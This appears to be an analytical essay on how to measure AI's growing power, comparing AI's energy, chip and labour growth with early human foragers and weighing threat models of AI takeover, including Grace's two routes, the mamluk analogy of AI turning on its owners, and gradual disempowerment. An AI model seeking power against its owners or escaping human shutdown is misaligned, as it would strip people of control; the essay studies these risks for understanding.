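The number of copies can also grow much faster than a human population. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. The human population has doubled about every 73 years since 1800. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million of the most advanced agents at once.

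But a million copies of one model aren't equivalent to a million people. On the theory that more people have more ideas, much of the value of a large population comes from people trying different things. Copies of the same model may tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Epoch AI also argues in one of its reports that the difficulty of dividing up a problem and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. For control over others, however, similarity could be an advantage. Ten thousand copies with the same goal might need little organising, unlike ten thousand farmers who want different things.

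### Why energy misses most of what AI can do

The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. If the tasks themselves had stayed the same, AI could have done 15 times as many of them. After two years at these rates, electricity use would be 2.25 times its starting level and the number of tasks 225 times, so electricity use alone would understate the growth in tasks by a factor of 100.

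Energy capture also misses gains in human efficiency, but those came far more slowly. Ironmakers took most of a thousand years to learn to use charcoal ten times as efficiently.

Prices have followed a similar path. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the cost of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate of five- to tenfold a year. It also cites studies with results from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

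AI's total electricity use has kept rising because people use the electricity saved by efficiency gains to do more. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) explains that larger models and growing demand have outweighed those gains. The tasks have also changed, and while a simple text query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, a request to an agent that reasons at length uses about 50.

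Kauf (2026) points out in *Key questions on energy and AI* that data centres already use enough electricity to produce more simple text than all the world's adults could read. At 0.3 watt-hours a query, the 485 TWh they use each year could power about 1.6 quadrillion answers, or more than 700 a day for every adult. Much of the growth in demand that the IEA expects must therefore come from other uses, including agents whose work people mostly do not read, which matters more for control than the amount of electricity they use.

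Extrapolating electricity use gives very different dates for when AI might use half the world's electricity. Nachtrieb and Smith project that this will happen by about 2050. They appear to count all data-centre electricity as AI's, and their growth rates of 15 per cent a year for AI and about 3 per cent for electricity in general seem to put the date closer to 2060. If AI instead started from 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025 and kept growing at that year's rate of 50 per cent, the date would be 2039. The IEA's central projection is much more modest, with all data centres using about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030.

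Another reason to keep tracking energy is that AI systems cannot run without it. Their energy use shows how much they depend on power stations and grids that people operate, and roughly where people could switch them off.

### Work, chips and scores

One direct measure of AI's capacity is the work it can do. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best reported rate thus rose 16-fold in about a year, while AI's share of the world's electricity use stayed very small.

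The index is a share, so it can rise only another 2.4-fold however capable AI becomes. It also measures what agents could do, not how much of the world's remote work they do. Surveys offer evidence of actual use. In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five American workers said AI now does work that they used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

The closest equivalent to Morris's index is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. Like the Seshat team's scale of social complexity, the index doesn't provide a growth factor, so it can't show that AI has become, for example, three times as capable. It also measures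 ability under test conditions, and a system with a very high score but no access to money, machines or the internet would have little power over anyone.

Installed hardware has the opposite fault, since it measures resources without ability. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the January total. But its owner could replace the model running there, so chips are not a fixed part of any AI system the way muscle is part of an animal.

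AI's share of electricity use most resembles the human share of plant growth where data centres are concentrated. Data centres of all kinds use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. In such places, they may leave less electricity for others or make it more expensive. Ostrovsky cites a market monitor's finding that data centres contributed up to a quarter of a 76 per cent rise in wholesale electricity prices in part of the United States in early 2026, though some analysts blame poor demand forecasts instead. The fast memory chips that AI needs are also scarce, and the shortage is likely to last at least until the end of 2027.

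### Would these measures have spotted the foragers?

By the start of the Holocene, people had probably already helped to wipe out most of the largest land animals, many of them when the human population was smaller than it was by then. An observer at that time who used these measures to judge whether humans were a danger to other large animals would have seen one middling species among thousands. Each forager captured about 5,000 kcal a day. All of them together used about as much energy as one large nuclear reactor produces today, and they made up about 0.2 per cent of the mass of land mammals.

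Humans and their livestock did not reach half of the world's mammal mass until the mid-19th century, more than ten thousand years after most of those extinctions. Anyone relying on that share as a warning would have received it far too late. Similarly, AI's use of only 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity is not evidence that it could not seriously harm people.

There is, however, a good case that lasting control depends on resources. The foragers could exterminate a species, but they could decide little else about the living world. They had little effect on the oceans, and on land they probably could not have saved the mammoth if they had wanted to. People gained lasting control over what grows where and which animals breed when they began farming, and that control grew with the resources they commanded. On this view, an AI system with few resources might cause a disaster but could not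 gain lasting control of the world.

Both arguments seem right, and which one matters depends on the outcome one fears. If it is human extinction, the mammoths are the relevant precedent, because hunters wiped them out despite having little control over anything else. If it is AI deciding the long-run future in place of people, resources matter much more, because the ability to destroy a civilisation is not enough to steer it.

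Two further differences weaken the comparison, and both make AI look less dangerous than the foragers were. People can cut off the chips, electricity and repairs that AI systems need, whereas mammoths could not cut off the foragers' supplies. A large data centre also takes about two years to build. People can watch for signs of trouble and respond, while mammoths had no way of noticing that their species was in decline. These protections could weaken if people came to rely on AI so heavily that switching it off would do them great harm too.

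### Three views of what to watch

People who expect AI to transform the economy track output and the resources used to produce it. As Epoch AI describes their argument, a shortage of workers limits growth, and companies can double the number of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population can grow. If AI could fully replace human workers, the economy might grow many times faster. A large rise in the growth rate of world output would be strong evidence for this view, as would a large share of the world's income going to AI.

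Neither has happened. Even if seven million digital workers could do every job, they would add only about 0.2 per cent to the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers. Investment is moving faster. Spending on AI computing infrastructure reached 1.4 per cent of American output in early 2026, double its earlier share. On this view, output is a better measure to watch than energy. The IEA estimates that AI-driven economic growth would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, because most of the growth would be in services that use little energy.

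Others worry more about military or strategic advantage. Grace describes two routes to control when she sets out the case for AI takeover, which she goes on to criticise. AI might gather power and resources gradually, and measures of output should detect this. Or it might destroy humanity quickly, either through exceptional skill at strategy and at designing new technology, or by finding a highly destructive idea just beyond human reach. The electricity figures would give no warning of the second route.

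Someone who holds this view would look for signs that an AI system, or a state using one, could disable its opponents before they could respond. The size of the leader's advantage matters. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking and related skills. A lead that short may not overcome deterrence, since rivals would soon have similar tools. But as with war-making capacity, nobody can be sure how large an advantage is until someone uses it. Laboratory tests can show that a system finds weaknesses in software, but not whether it could defeat an army.

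A third group tracks how many decisions pass from people to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the fullest statement of this view. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of what people do more cheaply, institutions will depend on people less and have less reason to serve them.

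Competition then makes it hard to stop replacing people with AI. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that does not, and a country that holds back may fall behind its neighbours. Losses of human influence can also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence governments, which would make it harder for voters to protect workers. All of this could happen even if no AI system seeks power and no single step looks like a takeover.

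On this account, the evidence would be AI deciding who gets a loan or a job, what a law should say, or which targets an army attacks, with people approving the results as a formality. A fall in workers' share of income would also count, as would governments raising most of their revenue from AI companies instead of citizens' wages.

Good data of this kind are scarce. By Epoch AI's count, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge the use of AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Only 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, and AI did not necessarily choose the problem in those papers.

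A measure of AI's power should capture who prevails when people and an AI system disagree, and how hard it would be for people to take the decision back. Counting decisions would be a poor measure. A spam filter sorts billions of messages and a thermostat controls a house's heating, but neither has taken power from anyone, because their owners can easily overrule them. Returning loan approvals to human staff would be easy for a bank that handed them to AI last month, but not for one that dismissed its loan officers ten years ago.

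The three approaches would give very different results in some possible futures. If AI used 30 per cent of the world's electricity, but only to design medicines and make films to order, it would appear enormously powerful by output and energy use, although people would still be making all the important decisions. If it used 1 per cent but ran most companies and ministries, and nobody left in them understood the work well enough to take over, its low electricity use would be falsely reassuring. The third approach is therefore the best guide to control over others, though it is also the hardest to turn into a number.

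### Livestock or rivals?

Almost all AI systems today belong to companies or governments that use them for their own ends. It seems natural to count them towards human power, as we do cattle, which together weigh more than humans but have no control over what happens to them. By this measure, every new data centre adds to human power, and a rise in AI's share of electricity use is no more alarming than a rise in the number of cattle.

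But ownership alone doesn't settle the matter. The sultans of Egypt bought mamluks, boys from abroad whom they trained as slave soldiers. The mamluks were among the sultans' most valuable assets until 1250, when they killed the sultan. They then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. Before that, they had used a small part of the country's wealth and made up a tiny part of its population. Unlike cattle, though, they could plan together and controlled the weapons.

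AI is more like the mamluks than the cattle if it has goals that conflict with its owners' and could act on them successfully. Otherwise it is more like the cattle. Bales thinks highly capable systems in charge of crucial military and economic functions could plausibly dominate people even if they never chose to use their power. He allows one exception, in which AI systems that care about people build institutions to restrain other AI systems.

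Even perfectly obedient AI would increase some people's power more than others'. A small group could use it to seize control from everyone else, a possibility that Bales mentions but sets aside. Total human capacity would then rise while most people lost control over their future. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse, but an army of obedient machines would remove that check.

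Kulveit and colleagues describe a case that fits neither comparison. People could still own AI systems that have no tendency to rebel, yet be unable to stop using them without serious harm to themselves. Fossil fuels are a partial precedent. Coal and oil have no goals and always belong to someone, yet governments that agree they should burn less of them have found it very hard to do so.
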